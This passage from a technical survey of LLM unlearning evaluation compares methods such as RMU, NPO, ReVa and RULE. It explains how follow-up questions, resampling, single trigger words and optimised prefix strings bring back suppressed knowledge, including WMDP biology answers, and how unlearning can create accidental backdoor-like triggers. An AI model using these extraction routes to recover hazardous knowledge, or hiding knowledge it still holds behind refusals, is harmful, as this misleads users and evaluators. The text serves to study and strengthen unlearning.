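The following example uses made-up numbers to show why a flat distribution gives unstable answers. If a model picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the probability that two samples agree is

$$A=\sum_i p_i^2$$

One model strongly prefers a single option and the other hardly distinguishes between the four.

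| | Confident model | Uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 |
| Two samples agree, temperature 1 | 73% | 25% |
| Two samples agree, temperature 0.5 | 98% | 26% |
| Gap between the top two logits | 2.83 | 0.07 |

With four options, agreement can't fall below 25%, so the uncertain model is about as inconsistent as possible. Lowering the temperature makes the confident model almost perfectly consistent but barely helps the uncertain one, because its probabilities are too close together.

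Greedy decoding removes the variation between samples, since both models would then always choose their most probable option, but it doesn't protect the uncertain model from a change of format. The gap between two options' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is $\ln(0.85/0.05)=2.83$ for the confident model and $\ln(0.28/0.26)=0.07$ for the uncertain one. If moving a line break shifted this gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, the top two options would swap places about 40% of the time in the uncertain model and practically never in the confident one.

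A real model can be confident about some questions and guess at others. This was presumably true of Pan and Wang's original models, which changed about a third of their answers when asked to reconsider. Randomisation makes a model guess on more of the forget set.

### One forget-set word in an unrelated question

RMU's loss covers all the text in the forget set, including words that also appear elsewhere. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such words in questions on other subjects by replacing one wrong option in each of a set of MMLU multiple-choice questions with a term that occurs often in WMDP's forget set. For a model trained to forget Stephen King, the equivalent would be a question about the capital of Australia with "Stephen King" among the options.

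The change should not make the questions harder, since the new option is wrong and usually absurd. The original Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones. All the unlearned models did worse on the altered questions, even though unlearning had barely lowered their scores on the unaltered ones. In the table, the name after the comma is the retain loss, either KL divergence or squared error.

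| Model | Usual questions | With a forget-set word |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| NPO, KL | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO, squared error | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DPO, KL | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO, squared error | 53.5% | 24.9% |

RMU lost 9.5 points because of a single irrelevant term. The problem extends beyond feature randomisation to the DPO models, which learned to prefer refusals to the true text. With a squared-error retain loss, DPO fell to the level of blind guessing. Dang and colleagues did not test plain refusal training, which never lowers the probability of the forget-set text, so its sensitivity to irrelevant terms remains unknown.

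On average, RMU-type methods are more robust to forget-set words than NPO and DPO. Dang and colleagues conclude that this advantage is consistent, but NPO with a squared-error retain loss did almost exactly as well as Adaptive RMU. The choice of retain loss also matters a great deal, and the better choice depends on the method, since squared error was much better than KL for NPO and much worse for DPO.

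They compare this fragility to a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants in a model through its training data. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They think unlearning creates such triggers by accident. Training links words that are common in the forget set to the random target, so those words also disrupt the activations when they appear in other questions. Ordinary benchmarks reveal little of this because they seldom contain the trigger words.

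When Dang and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as they raised the coefficient $c$. A developer who tunes $c$ only for thorough forgetting may therefore choose a value that also makes answers to unrelated questions less stable.

The mathematical account is less convincing than the experiments. It treats the effect of a forget-set word as random noise, adding a normally distributed error with mean zero to the usual activations. The change in the output is then also random, and its spread grows with the size of the error. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a backdoor. If the word pulls activations towards one fixed vector, the error should consistently point in that direction rather than average out to zero.

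Sensitivity to single words could also explain why Pan and Wang's RMU models fell to chance on general-knowledge questions after five biology questions, but not after five sociology questions. The biology questions filled the prompt with forget-set words, which remained in the context when the model processed the new question.

By the same mechanism, how much RMU disrupts a forget-set question could depend on the question's vocabulary as well as the fact it asks for. "When was Stephen King born?" contains a name that unlearning has tied to the random target. "When was the author of *Carrie* born?" has the same answer but may contain fewer words from the forget set, in which case RMU would disrupt it less.

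### Refusal training after randomisation

More than half of the refusals from Gu and colleagues' model, which combined RMU with refusal training, disappeared after one follow-up question. This happened even though RMU might seem to make refusal training easier. If the activations for all forget-set questions lie close to one vector, the model could learn a single reply to that vector and give it regardless of wording.

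Combining refusal training with RMU keeps a weakness of each method. The refusal training still uses single questions paired with refusals, so the refusal still depends on a prompt that resembles those examples. When a refusal fails in a model that has had only refusal training, the model tends to give the true answer, often the same one each time. RMU removes that steady answer, so a model that has had both guesses instead. Its replies can vary both in whether it refuses and in what it says when it doesn't.

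The two made-up models can show the size of this effect. Suppose each learns to refuse a question in 60% of samples and otherwise chooses as before. Two samples agree if both are refusals or if both give the same option, so the probability of agreement is

$$0.6^2+0.4^2A$$

For the confident model, this is 48%, down from 73% without refusal training. For the uncertain model, it is 40%, up from 25%. Half-learned refusals therefore lower consistency in a model that retains the fact and raise it in a randomised model, though the randomised model is still the less consistent of the two.

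Gu and colleagues did not report the combined model's activations, so this explanation is an inference from the two losses. Refusal training may also have partly reversed RMU's steering, because it changes how the model processes the same forget-set questions.

### Gradient ascent and sharply peaked outputs

Gradient ascent also makes the true answer unlikely, but it tends to produce a sharply peaked distribution rather than a flat one. Gu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent or NPO, the first token of a model's answers to the WMDP biology questions had extremely low entropy. A few tokens had very large logits, including some that were rare or irrelevant to the question. The original model and the RMU model had smaller, more evenly spread logits.

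The slopes of the loss suggest how this happens. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true token, and

$$\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-p_y & \text{if } v=y\\ -p_v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each step lowers the logit of the true token and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The logit of a wrong token with a probability of 40% therefore rises four times as fast as that of one with 10%, so the likelier wrong token extends its lead. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that the loss controls only the target token. The rest of the probability can go to any other token, which can produce gibberish or invented answers.

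Gu and colleagues also attribute the peaked outputs to the lack of an upper limit on the loss. This explanation fits gradient ascent but not NPO, whose updates shrink as the true answer becomes improbable. NPO's peaked outputs therefore need another explanation, such as the strength or length of the training before its updates shrink.

In their later paper, Dang and colleagues argue that RMU and methods such as NPO rest on one principle, because both raise the loss on forget-set text. If $v$ is a small random vector with variance $\mu$, adding it to the activations $h$ gives an average loss of

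$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(h+v)\big]\approx\ell(h)+\frac{\mu}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\ell(h)\big)$$

The second term is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, so noise makes the true text less likely on average. The approximation is loose for RMU, which moves activations a long way towards a fixed target instead of adding a little fresh noise. Even if both methods raise the loss equally, one may give more consistent answers than the other, because the loss depends only on the probability of the true token. If that probability is 1%, the other 99% may be spread over thousands of tokens or concentrated on one.

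A useless model can look stable if it concentrates its probability on one output. If a model gives 99% of the probability to a single meaningless token, two samples will agree 98% of the time. On Gu and colleagues' second model, the NPO version chose the last option in 71.01% of cases when that option was "I don't know" and in 71.12% when it was an irrelevant sentence.

Peaked outputs also complicate the measure that Yang and colleagues use to detect remaining knowledge. Their free energy is

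$$E=-T\log\sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

and they interpret a low value as a sign that the model has a definite answer available. A few very large logits also make $E$ low, whether or not the favoured token means anything. Like the largest logit, free energy also changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, although the probabilities stay the same.

Even a peaked model may appear stable only while the format stays the same. Averaged across formats, the SimNPO version of Gu and colleagues' second model chose "I don't know" on 57.17% of questions, with a standard deviation of 49.46 percentage points. A model that always chose that option in four of the seven listed formats and never in the other three would produce almost exactly these figures, yet would look perfectly consistent within any one format.

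## What does an inconsistent answer show about the knowledge left in the model?

If an unlearned model answers "I don't know" when asked what year Stephen King was born, but gives the correct year, 1947, when the user asks again, it very probably still has the date. A change from 1952 to 1944 would be much weaker evidence, because a model that never learned the date would also give different years if it had to guess.

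### From "I don't know" to the right answer

A right answer is evidence of retained knowledge to the extent that an ignorant model would be unlikely to give it. A tester can write this as a ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{fact retained})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{fact absent})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the answer favours neither explanation. The table below uses made-up numbers and assumes that a model that still has the fact states it in 80% of its answers once it stops refusing.

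| Question | Chance that an ignorant model is right | Ratio for one right answer | Ratio for at least one right answer in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Four options | 25% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Birth year | 2% | 40 | 1.4 |
| Unusual full name | 0.01% | 8,000 | 157 |

If a model refuses a question and later gives the right year, that is strong evidence that it kept the knowledge, while the right option letter is only weak evidence. If the tester draws 64 answers and checks only whether any are right, even the right year is almost no evidence, because a model without the knowledge would give it at least once 73% of the time. Counting the right answers separates the two cases, since a model without the knowledge would give the right year about once in 64 answers and a model that kept it about 51 times.

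### From one wrong answer to another

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has to answer will guess, and its guesses will vary. When Pan and Wang prompted the RMU version of Zephyr to reconsider its answers, it changed more than a third of them and became slightly less accurate. This is consistent with guessing, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a different question might still bring it out.

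A wrong answer can also contain part of the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models for the full name of the invented author Moshe Ben-David and printed the most revealing of 128 answers at each of two decoding settings. The retrained model gave "Amos Golan" both times. The BLUR-NPO model gave "Yitzhak Ben-David" and "Yossi Ben-David". The researchers count both as successful unlearning, even though the surname is correct. Ben-David is a common Israeli surname, so the match may be chance. A tester could check by counting how often each model produces it.

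### From refusal to invention

If a model has lost a date and fails to refuse a question about it, it may invent one. An invented date shows that the refusal was unreliable, but shows little about whether the model retains the real one. A model retrained without the date and also trained to refuse could fail in the same way.

The refusals that disappeared in Gu and colleagues' two-round test show even less about what the model still knows, because the follow-up question allowed only "Yes" or "No". For example, their second model (Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B) refused 5.92% of the biology questions before unlearning and maintained 94% of those refusals in the follow-up. After refusal training, it refused 15.01% of the questions but maintained only 35% of those refusals. If the test used 1,200 questions, the model maintained about 67 refusals before the training and 64 after it, so the training did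 not increase the number of lasting refusals.

The trained model evidently still had the knowledge, because its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.70%, almost the same as before. The lost refusals are not evidence of this, since a model that knew nothing about biology could stop refusing in the same way.

### How much ordinary models vary

Models that have never undergone unlearning also give inconsistent answers. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) distinguish variation between runs of the same prompt from variation between paraphrases, and add a third kind, in which a model contradicts itself when asked which of several answers are correct and then which are incorrect. GPT-4 picked one option as the only correct answer to a maths question and then listed it among the incorrect ones. On a scale from 0 (no contradiction) to 100 (complete contradiction), GPT-4 averaged 40 and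 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a common test model for unlearning, averaged 80.

Consistent answers can be just as misleading. GPT-4's answers varied more between runs and paraphrases than those of most open models, but Ahn and Yin found that the open models often looked stable because they kept returning empty or invalid answers.

Refusals also vary when a model receives the same request repeatedly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Another language model labelled the replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

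At a temperature of 1, the label changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of requests. At a temperature of 0, where decoding is greedy, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling. For one model, labelling errors alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at a temperature of 0.

These were refusals of harmful requests, so the rates may not apply to admissions of ignorance. The copyright result is still relevant because copyright is one reason for unlearning. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright were unstable. A developer who made a model unlearn a book and then found that it refused questions about the book inconsistently would need to check how it behaved before the unlearning.

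Even without unlearning, models can change their answers when asked again within a conversation, so this kind of test has its own baseline rate of inconsistency. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then challenged them for nine more turns at a temperature of zero. With "Think again", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths questions fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. Its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points when they repeated the question without a challenge. In a separate trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they added a rewording of the question to "Think again", and accuracy fell from 81.6% to 72.5%. Newer commercial models may be steadier, but much of the research on unlearning uses open models at least as old as these.

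Accuracy can also rise without any hidden knowledge. On an exam so hard that GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, repeated challenges added roughly two points. He and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes switched from a wrong guess to a right one by chance. They describe the process with two probabilities, $p_{TF}$ for a change from right to wrong at each turn and $p_{FT}$ for the reverse. If these stay constant, accuracy approaches

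$$\text{Acc}_\infty=\frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}$$

Suppose a model with no knowledge switches with probability $s$ to a random one of the other $m-1$ options. It then changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability $p_{TF}=s$ and a wrong answer to the right one with probability $p_{FT}=s/(m-1)$, so over repeated queries its accuracy approaches $1/m$ for any $s>0$. An unlearned model that starts below 25% on four-option questions can therefore rise to 25% by guessing. But the NPO version of Llama nearly doubled its accuracy, to 47.76%, when Pan and Wang asked it to reconsider. Guessing can't explain that result, so it is good evidence of retained knowledge.

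### The original model as a control

Format deviation measures how much the rate of choosing "I don't know" varies between prompt formats. In Gu and colleagues' second model, it fell from 23.67 percentage points before refusal training to 11.32 afterward. Without the original model's figure as a baseline, a tester might mistake the remaining deviation for damage from unlearning.

The original model's high figure may come from the one format that tells it to choose "I don't know" when unsure. If its rate was the same in the other six formats and higher in this one, the deviation and the average rate of 12.14% would imply a rate of about 2.5% in those six and 70% in this one. The same calculation for the refusal-trained model gives about 5% and 37.5%. If so, refusal training made the model less responsive to that instruction, but confirming this would require the rates for each format.

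Whether a model repeats its answer when asked again is no better a guide to its knowledge. Both versions of this model kept 100% of their multiple-choice answers, but the second prompt includes the earlier choice, so a model that always copied it would get the same score. Answers can also become very unstable while the knowledge remains. When Gu and colleagues steered Zephyr's activations towards a refusal without first applying RMU, its accuracy stayed between 64% and 65%, but the share of answers it kept when asked again fell from 86.5% to about 30%.

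### The retrained model also "leaks"

Testing the original model shows how much inconsistency was there before unlearning. A tester also needs a model retrained without the forget set to find out what a model can answer without that data. The correct answer to the question about the bus to Hel is 669, the number that replaced 666. The article was not in the training data of Reisizadeh and colleagues' retrained model, which answered with meaningless codes under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 samples gave 669.

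The number 669 is easy to guess because it differs from 666 by one digit. If a model with no knowledge of the article has a 5% chance of giving 669 in each answer, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 answers will contain it. Even at 1% per answer, the chance is 47%. The NPO and BLUR-NPO models also produced 669 among 64 samples, but that alone doesn't show that either retained knowledge of the article.

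The same problem affects whole benchmarks. On TOFU, the retrained model's leak@128, its expected score for the most revealing of 128 answers, was 0.622. One way to take this into account is to measure how much of the gap between the retrained and original models remains after unlearning:

$$\text{remaining gap}=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{retrained}}}$$

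Here $L$ is leak@k. The result is 0% for a model that leaks as much as the retrained one and 100% for one that leaks as much as the original. The table gives this percentage for Reisizadeh and colleagues' published scores.

| Model | k=1 | k=8 | k=64 | k=128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 77% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| NPO+ENT | 65% | 53% | 53% | 54% |
| NPO | 31% | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| BLUR-NPO | −50% | −29% | −25% | −27% |
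| LoUK | −101% | −69% | −30% | −8% |

The NPO figures support resampling. The remaining gap grew from 31% to 47% with repeated sampling, which would not be expected if the extra samples had only given the model more chances to guess. Sampling evidently brought out some knowledge that the retrained model lacked. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the retrained model at every $k$, so their high absolute scores are not evidence of retained knowledge.

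Average results don't prove complete forgetting either, because a model can do better than the retrained one on average and still leak a particular fact. In 128 answers each about the field of Ji-Yeon Park's books, the retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology, while BLUR-NPO's was leadership, which is correct. Models therefore have to be compared question by question, using how often each gives the correct answer.

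The retrained model scores so well partly because TOFU's fictional authors resemble one another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the held-out ones. Since the authors' lives are supposed to be unrelated, Feng and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains accidental patterns. A model that learns the retain set can use those patterns to guess about the forget set.

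### Tests that supply the answer

This result is part of Feng and colleagues' broader argument that tests can put information into a model that evaluators then mistake for leftover knowledge. They mainly criticise tests that fine-tune the unlearned model a little, or place a specially optimised string before each question. They estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits. Storing the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions would take about 1,430 bits. Such a string could therefore, in principle, contain enough information to produce the reported accuracy of nearly 55%.

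That is only an upper limit on what the string could carry. Those tests optimised it on fewer than ten examples, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to hundreds of other questions. Feng and colleagues' own experiment is more persuasive. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to optimise a string. Adding the string before each question raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information about the answers, but it may also have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had or handle the format better.

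They also object that results depend on the task. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but only 26.3% when they checked its written answers. Rankings can also change. In a test that searched for short prompts leading to the right answer, RMU and NPO both looked slightly better than the original model on option letters, but NPO often looked worse on written answers.

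This criticism applies more to some ways of repeating an ordinary question than to others. A paraphrase adds almost no information to the prompt, and resampling adds none. A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Telling the model that its first choice was wrong also helps it, because that rules out an option.

With Leak@k, the tester also adds information after the model has answered, by using the correct answer to choose the most revealing sample. Choosing one of 128 answers can add as much as seven bits of information, since $2^7=128$. A user without the answer key would see a list of bus numbers that included 669. The user could infer that 669 was right if it appeared far more often than the others, but not if it appeared only once.

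### Whether one leak is a failure

Reisizadeh and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a single leaked answer can be catastrophic and that unlearning succeeds if the model leaks nothing even in the worst case. If a company's chatbot reveals someone's address, telling that person that it rarely does so is unlikely to reassure them.

Feng and colleagues partly agree. They want fewer tests that add information, but they also write that a model has not truly unlearned information it can still give in another format, and they recommend that researchers report leakage across formats. Developers therefore can't use their criticism to justify ignoring an answer that returns after a simple paraphrase.

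The remaining disagreement is about what a leak shows. An answer can do harm whether the model remembered it or guessed it, so counting every disclosure makes sense when the aim is to prevent harm. The same rule is too strict as a test of memory, because even the retrained model fails it. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that an absence of leaks is sufficient for success, but a model that has forgotten an answer can still leak it by guessing.

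### Removing a fact and covering it up

A model can stop giving a fact without losing it. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (EMNLP 2025), Sun, Manakul and colleagues distinguish unlearning, which removes a fact, from obfuscation, which suppresses it by adding incorrect or irrelevant information. An obfuscated model gains new knowledge and may keep the old. To tell the two apart, they ask the model further questions and check whether it is as uncertain as a random guesser.

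A model trained to say that Stephen King was born in 1952 might give that year every time and pass any test of consistency. It would still have an answer where a model that had never learned his birth year would be unsure, and a different question might bring back the correct year, 1947. Gu and colleagues also object to such substitutes because users find a plausible false fact more misleading than an admission of uncertainty.

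Refusal training doesn't exactly fit the definition of obfuscation, since "I don't know" is not a false fact about King, but it raises the same suspicion because the model can still hold the true answer. Feature randomisation is meant to make the model's answers uncertain, so uncertainty on the trained questions is only weak evidence of removal. The model might be uncertain only when the prompt contains words from the forget set. A model can therefore still hold a fact when its answers are stable, or have lost it when they vary.

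### Does instability deserve the name dishonesty?

Gu and colleagues call an unlearned model dishonest if it gives an answer, makes one up, or takes back an admission that it doesn't know. They judge the model from the user's point of view, since a confident made-up answer misleads the reader whatever caused it.

The word fits best when a model says it doesn't know something that it can be shown to answer correctly. The refusal-trained model comes close to this, since it still picked the right option for 70.70% of the questions. Even there, its developers caused the mismatch by training it to refuse.

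The word "dishonest" fits less well in the other cases. A model that correctly says "1947" has not unlearned the fact, but its answer is true. A model that guesses 1952 and then 1944 may have no hidden answer, and "unreliable" describes that fault without implying one. Models that have not undergone unlearning also change many answers under mild pressure, so if instability alone were dishonest, much of the dishonesty found after unlearning would have been there before.

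"Dishonest" is still a reasonable label for what Gu and colleagues measure if readers take it to describe how the model behaves toward users. It doesn't show that the knowledge is still there, because a model that has completely lost a fact can get a bad honesty score. A model that has kept the fact can also get a good score by refusing consistently.

### Three promises and the tests they need

A developer who says a model has forgotten something could mean that nobody can obtain the information from it, that it behaves like a model retrained without the information, or that users will consistently get "I don't know" as an answer. One of these can be true without the others.

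If the promise is that nobody can obtain the information, the test has to look for the worst case. For one fact and a set $F$ of question forms, a tester could report

$$W_k=\max_{f\in F}\ \text{leak@}k(f)$$

which is the leakage for the form that reveals most. An average over forms won't do, because a user needs only one that works. An average over facts won't do either for the person whose address is the exception. No finite test covers every form, so the developer also has to state which forms and how many samples the promise covers. Gu and colleagues likewise observe that researchers generally define robustness against a specified threat, without an absolute guarantee. For facts that are easy to guess, the promise is impossible to keep literally, and the tester has to ask how much more the model reveals than a retrained one.

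The promise to match a retrained model requires a comparison of the two models' whole distributions of answers. After grouping answers with the same meaning, a tester could measure the distance for a question $q$ as

$$d(q)=\frac12\sum_a\big|p_U(a\mid q)-p_R(a\mid q)\big|$$

where $p_U(a\mid q)$ and $p_R(a\mid q)$ are the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give answer $a$. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no answers in common.

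Inconsistent answers do not count against a model under this measure. If both models guess evenly among 50 birth years, the distance is zero, even though two answers sampled from either model will match only 2% of the time. A model that always refuses would be at the maximum distance from a retrained model that always invents a name. Two retrained models can also differ because of random choices in training, so a tester should retrain more than once to learn how small a distance is realistic.

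If the goal is for the model to answer consistently that it doesn't know, the tester should simulate typical use by asking each question in several ordinary wordings, at the temperature the product uses, and following up within the conversation. The tester should then measure the share of questions that the model refuses every time. A model that refuses 95% of the time will refuse five independent attempts in a row only 77% of the time. The test also needs questions from the retain set, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. Checking whether the model actually lacks the knowledge requires a separate test, such as multiple-choice accuracy.

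The promise a developer should make depends on why they are unlearning. Feng and colleagues connect privacy laws, including Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation and California's consumer privacy rules, with two kinds of unlearning. Exact unlearning aims for a model identical to one retrained without the data, while approximate unlearning aims to reduce the data's influence without guaranteeing complete removal. The retrained model is the ideal for both, even though it may generate false claims about the person who asked to be forgotten. The worst case matters most for hazardous knowledge, which Feng and colleagues associate with what they call heuristic unlearning, where a model is trained to refuse to produce that knowledge.

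## Can unlearned models be made to answer consistently?

Most proposed remedies target one kind of repeated question. A method that makes refusals last through a conversation may do nothing for multiple-choice questions, and a method that stops leaks under resampling may fail when the user rewords the question. Evaluations of each remedy therefore need to include questions it was not designed for.

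### Making refusals last

Gu and colleagues designed ReVa, short for Refusal-Vector Alignment, to make models keep refusing after a follow-up question. It starts from a model that has already undergone RMU, which pushes forget-set activations towards a random vector. ReVa then pushes them towards the model's activations when it is about to respond that it doesn't know something.

To find that state, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, about impossible events, unknown people and future discoveries. One asks how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. A long instruction before each question tells the model to admit ignorance and never to invent details. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and averaged them over the 20 questions, which gave one vector $r$ for each layer. The forget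 loss is the same as RMU's, with $r$ in place of the random vector $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)-c\,r\big\|_2^2$$

A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text protects other knowledge. The best results on Zephyr-7B came from layer 18 of 32, and training took about 6 minutes. Because the forget set here is running text, training never pairs a question with a refusal, so the model can't learn to refuse a particular question layout. The same 20 questions can also be reused for any other forget set on the same model.

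The vector $r$ is a rough measure of ignorance, though. Gu and colleagues average the activations without subtracting a matching average for questions the model can answer, so $r$ also reflects whatever else the 20 prompts have in common, including the long instruction.

The table compares ReVa with the earlier combination of RMU and refusal training on open questions from WMDP's biology section. BLUR is the RMU variant from the same comparison.

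| Model | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds | Refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU + refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Models trained with ReVa refuse about as often as models given refusal training, but they maintain far more of their refusals when asked "Are you really sure you don't know?" On BLUR, they maintain almost all of them. Gu and colleagues say little about the BLUR result, although it is by far the best in their table. It calls for some caution, because a model that had learned to reply "Yes" to the follow-up would score just as well.

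They also tried a longer test of ReVa, with five rounds and reworded follow-up questions instead of a request for "Yes" or "No". The share of questions refused fell steadily:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 63.98% | 51.52% | 41.20% | 31.78% | 25.49% |

About a fifth of the remaining refusals disappear in each round, so the figures closely follow

$$R_n\approx 64\%\times 0.79^{\,n-1}$$

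A refusal that has lasted a few rounds doesn't appear any more likely to last another. If the trend continued, the model would refuse only about 8% of the questions by the tenth round. Gu and colleagues argue that ReVa slows, rather than prevents, the loss of honest behaviour. They ran no other method through five rounds, so the test doesn't show how much slower the loss is with ReVa.

The answers that replace the lost refusals probably reveal little real knowledge. ReVa's multiple-choice accuracy on the same subject is 30.56%, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 64.70% for the original model. When the model stops refusing, it will therefore mostly make up answers, which is still dishonest by Gu and colleagues' definition.

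### The same model on multiple-choice questions

ReVa declines about 61% of open questions but rarely chooses "I don't know" when it is offered as a multiple-choice option. Gu and colleagues give two different rates for how often it chose that option, 7.18% in their main comparison and 3.18% in their comparison of layers. It is unclear which is correct, although the other figures for the model agree. In the comparison of layers, ReVa chose an irrelevant sentence in the same position slightly more often (3.50%).

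ReVa appears stable across prompt formats, with a standard deviation of only 2.24 percentage points in how often it chose "I don't know", compared with 12.13 for RMU. A standard deviation that small implies that ReVa chose this option at most about one time in six, even in the format that tells it to do so when unsure. Its apparent consistency therefore partly reflects how rarely it chooses "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions.

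With ReVa, the model is fairly consistent when it replies in its own words, but its multiple-choice answers remain close to guesswork. When asked a second time, it kept only 36.39% of its answers, compared with 86.50% for the original model. Applying ReVa at layers 21 or 24 raised this to about 55%, but the model then refused fewer open questions (51.11% and 43.30%, respectively).

### Why refusal needs erasure first

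ReVa hardly works on a model that has not undergone RMU. Applied directly to the original Zephyr at four different layers, it produced refusal rates of 1.69% to 2.67%, compared with 1.85% without it. Gu and colleagues conclude that refusal alignment without earlier randomisation is only superficial, but at these rates the model hardly refused at all. More likely, ReVa shifts the model only slightly towards "I don't know", which is too little to override a confident answer but enough once RMU has removed that confidence.

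This favours methods that combine erasure with refusal, such as Yang and colleagues' Distinguishable Deletion, so that the model both loses the knowledge and declines questions about it. The two steps can conflict, however, because refusal needs a clear signal that the question belongs to the forget set, and erasure can blur that signal along with the facts.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues propose an unlearning method called DF-MCQ in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. It trains the model on multiple-choice questions about a person until the model gives every option about the same probability. For Stephen King's birth year, the model would give 1947 about the same probability as each of three wrong years. They report that this training also leads the model to refuse most questions about the person.

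Flattening can remove a model's preference for the right answer, but only a refusal or some other fixed reply can make its answers consistent.

### Training on the model's own leaks

To address resampling, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE (Robust Unlearning under Leak@k). Ordinary unlearning uses a fixed forget set, which might contain one answer to the question about Ji-Yeon Park's books, a sentence saying that they focus on leadership. The model could express the same fact in many other sentences, and repeated sampling may eventually produce one that training did not suppress.

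RULE looks for those sentences during training. After an initial round of unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers every forget-set and retain-set question several times, with random sampling.
2. An automatic score picks out the answers that reveal the right information. RULE adds leaking answers about forget-set questions to the forget set, and correct answers about other questions to the retain set.
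3. The model undergoes another round of unlearning on the enlarged sets.

If $s(\hat y,y)$ scores how much a sampled answer $\hat y$ reveals of the true answer $y$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the enlarged forget set is

$$\tilde D_F=D_F\cup\{(x,\hat y): s(\hat y,y)\ge\tau\}$$

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each forget-set question in TOFU and 5 to each retain-set question, then trained for five epochs (passes through the data). They repeated this cycle three times. The whole process took about two hours, compared with 10 minutes for the initial unlearning alone.

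The table gives leak@k for both benchmarks, at a temperature of 1 and without a top-$p$ cut-off. The last column is the average score on retain-set questions, where higher is better. PMC trains the model on its own preferred answers to forget-set questions.

| Benchmark and model | k=1 | k=8 | k=64 | k=128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, retrained model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
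| TOFU, gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| TOFU, PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TOFU, RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.397 |
| MUSE, NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| MUSE, BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| MUSE, RULE with NPO | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

On TOFU, gradient difference alone leaked the answer to more than 80% of questions in 128 samples. RULE reduced this to 4.1%, equivalent to about 16 questions out of 400, and the score on the retain set rose slightly above the original model's 0.369.

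Three rounds of 20 samples could miss a rare leak. If a question leaks in 1% of answers, 20 samples will include a leak only 18% of the time, and all 60 only 45% of the time. A user who draws 128 answers would see one 72% of the time. RULE did so well anyway, which suggests that suppressing the leaks it found also suppressed others it hadn't found.

Still, the TOFU test is easy for this method. RULE used the same 400 questions in training, and the entailment model that scores the final answers also selected the leaks used in training. Any leak that the entailment model tends to overlook would be missed in both training and testing. The unlearned model might even have learned to phrase the facts in ways the scorer misses. A better check would use a different judge, such as GPT-4o-mini, which Reisizadeh and colleagues use elsewhere on TOFU.

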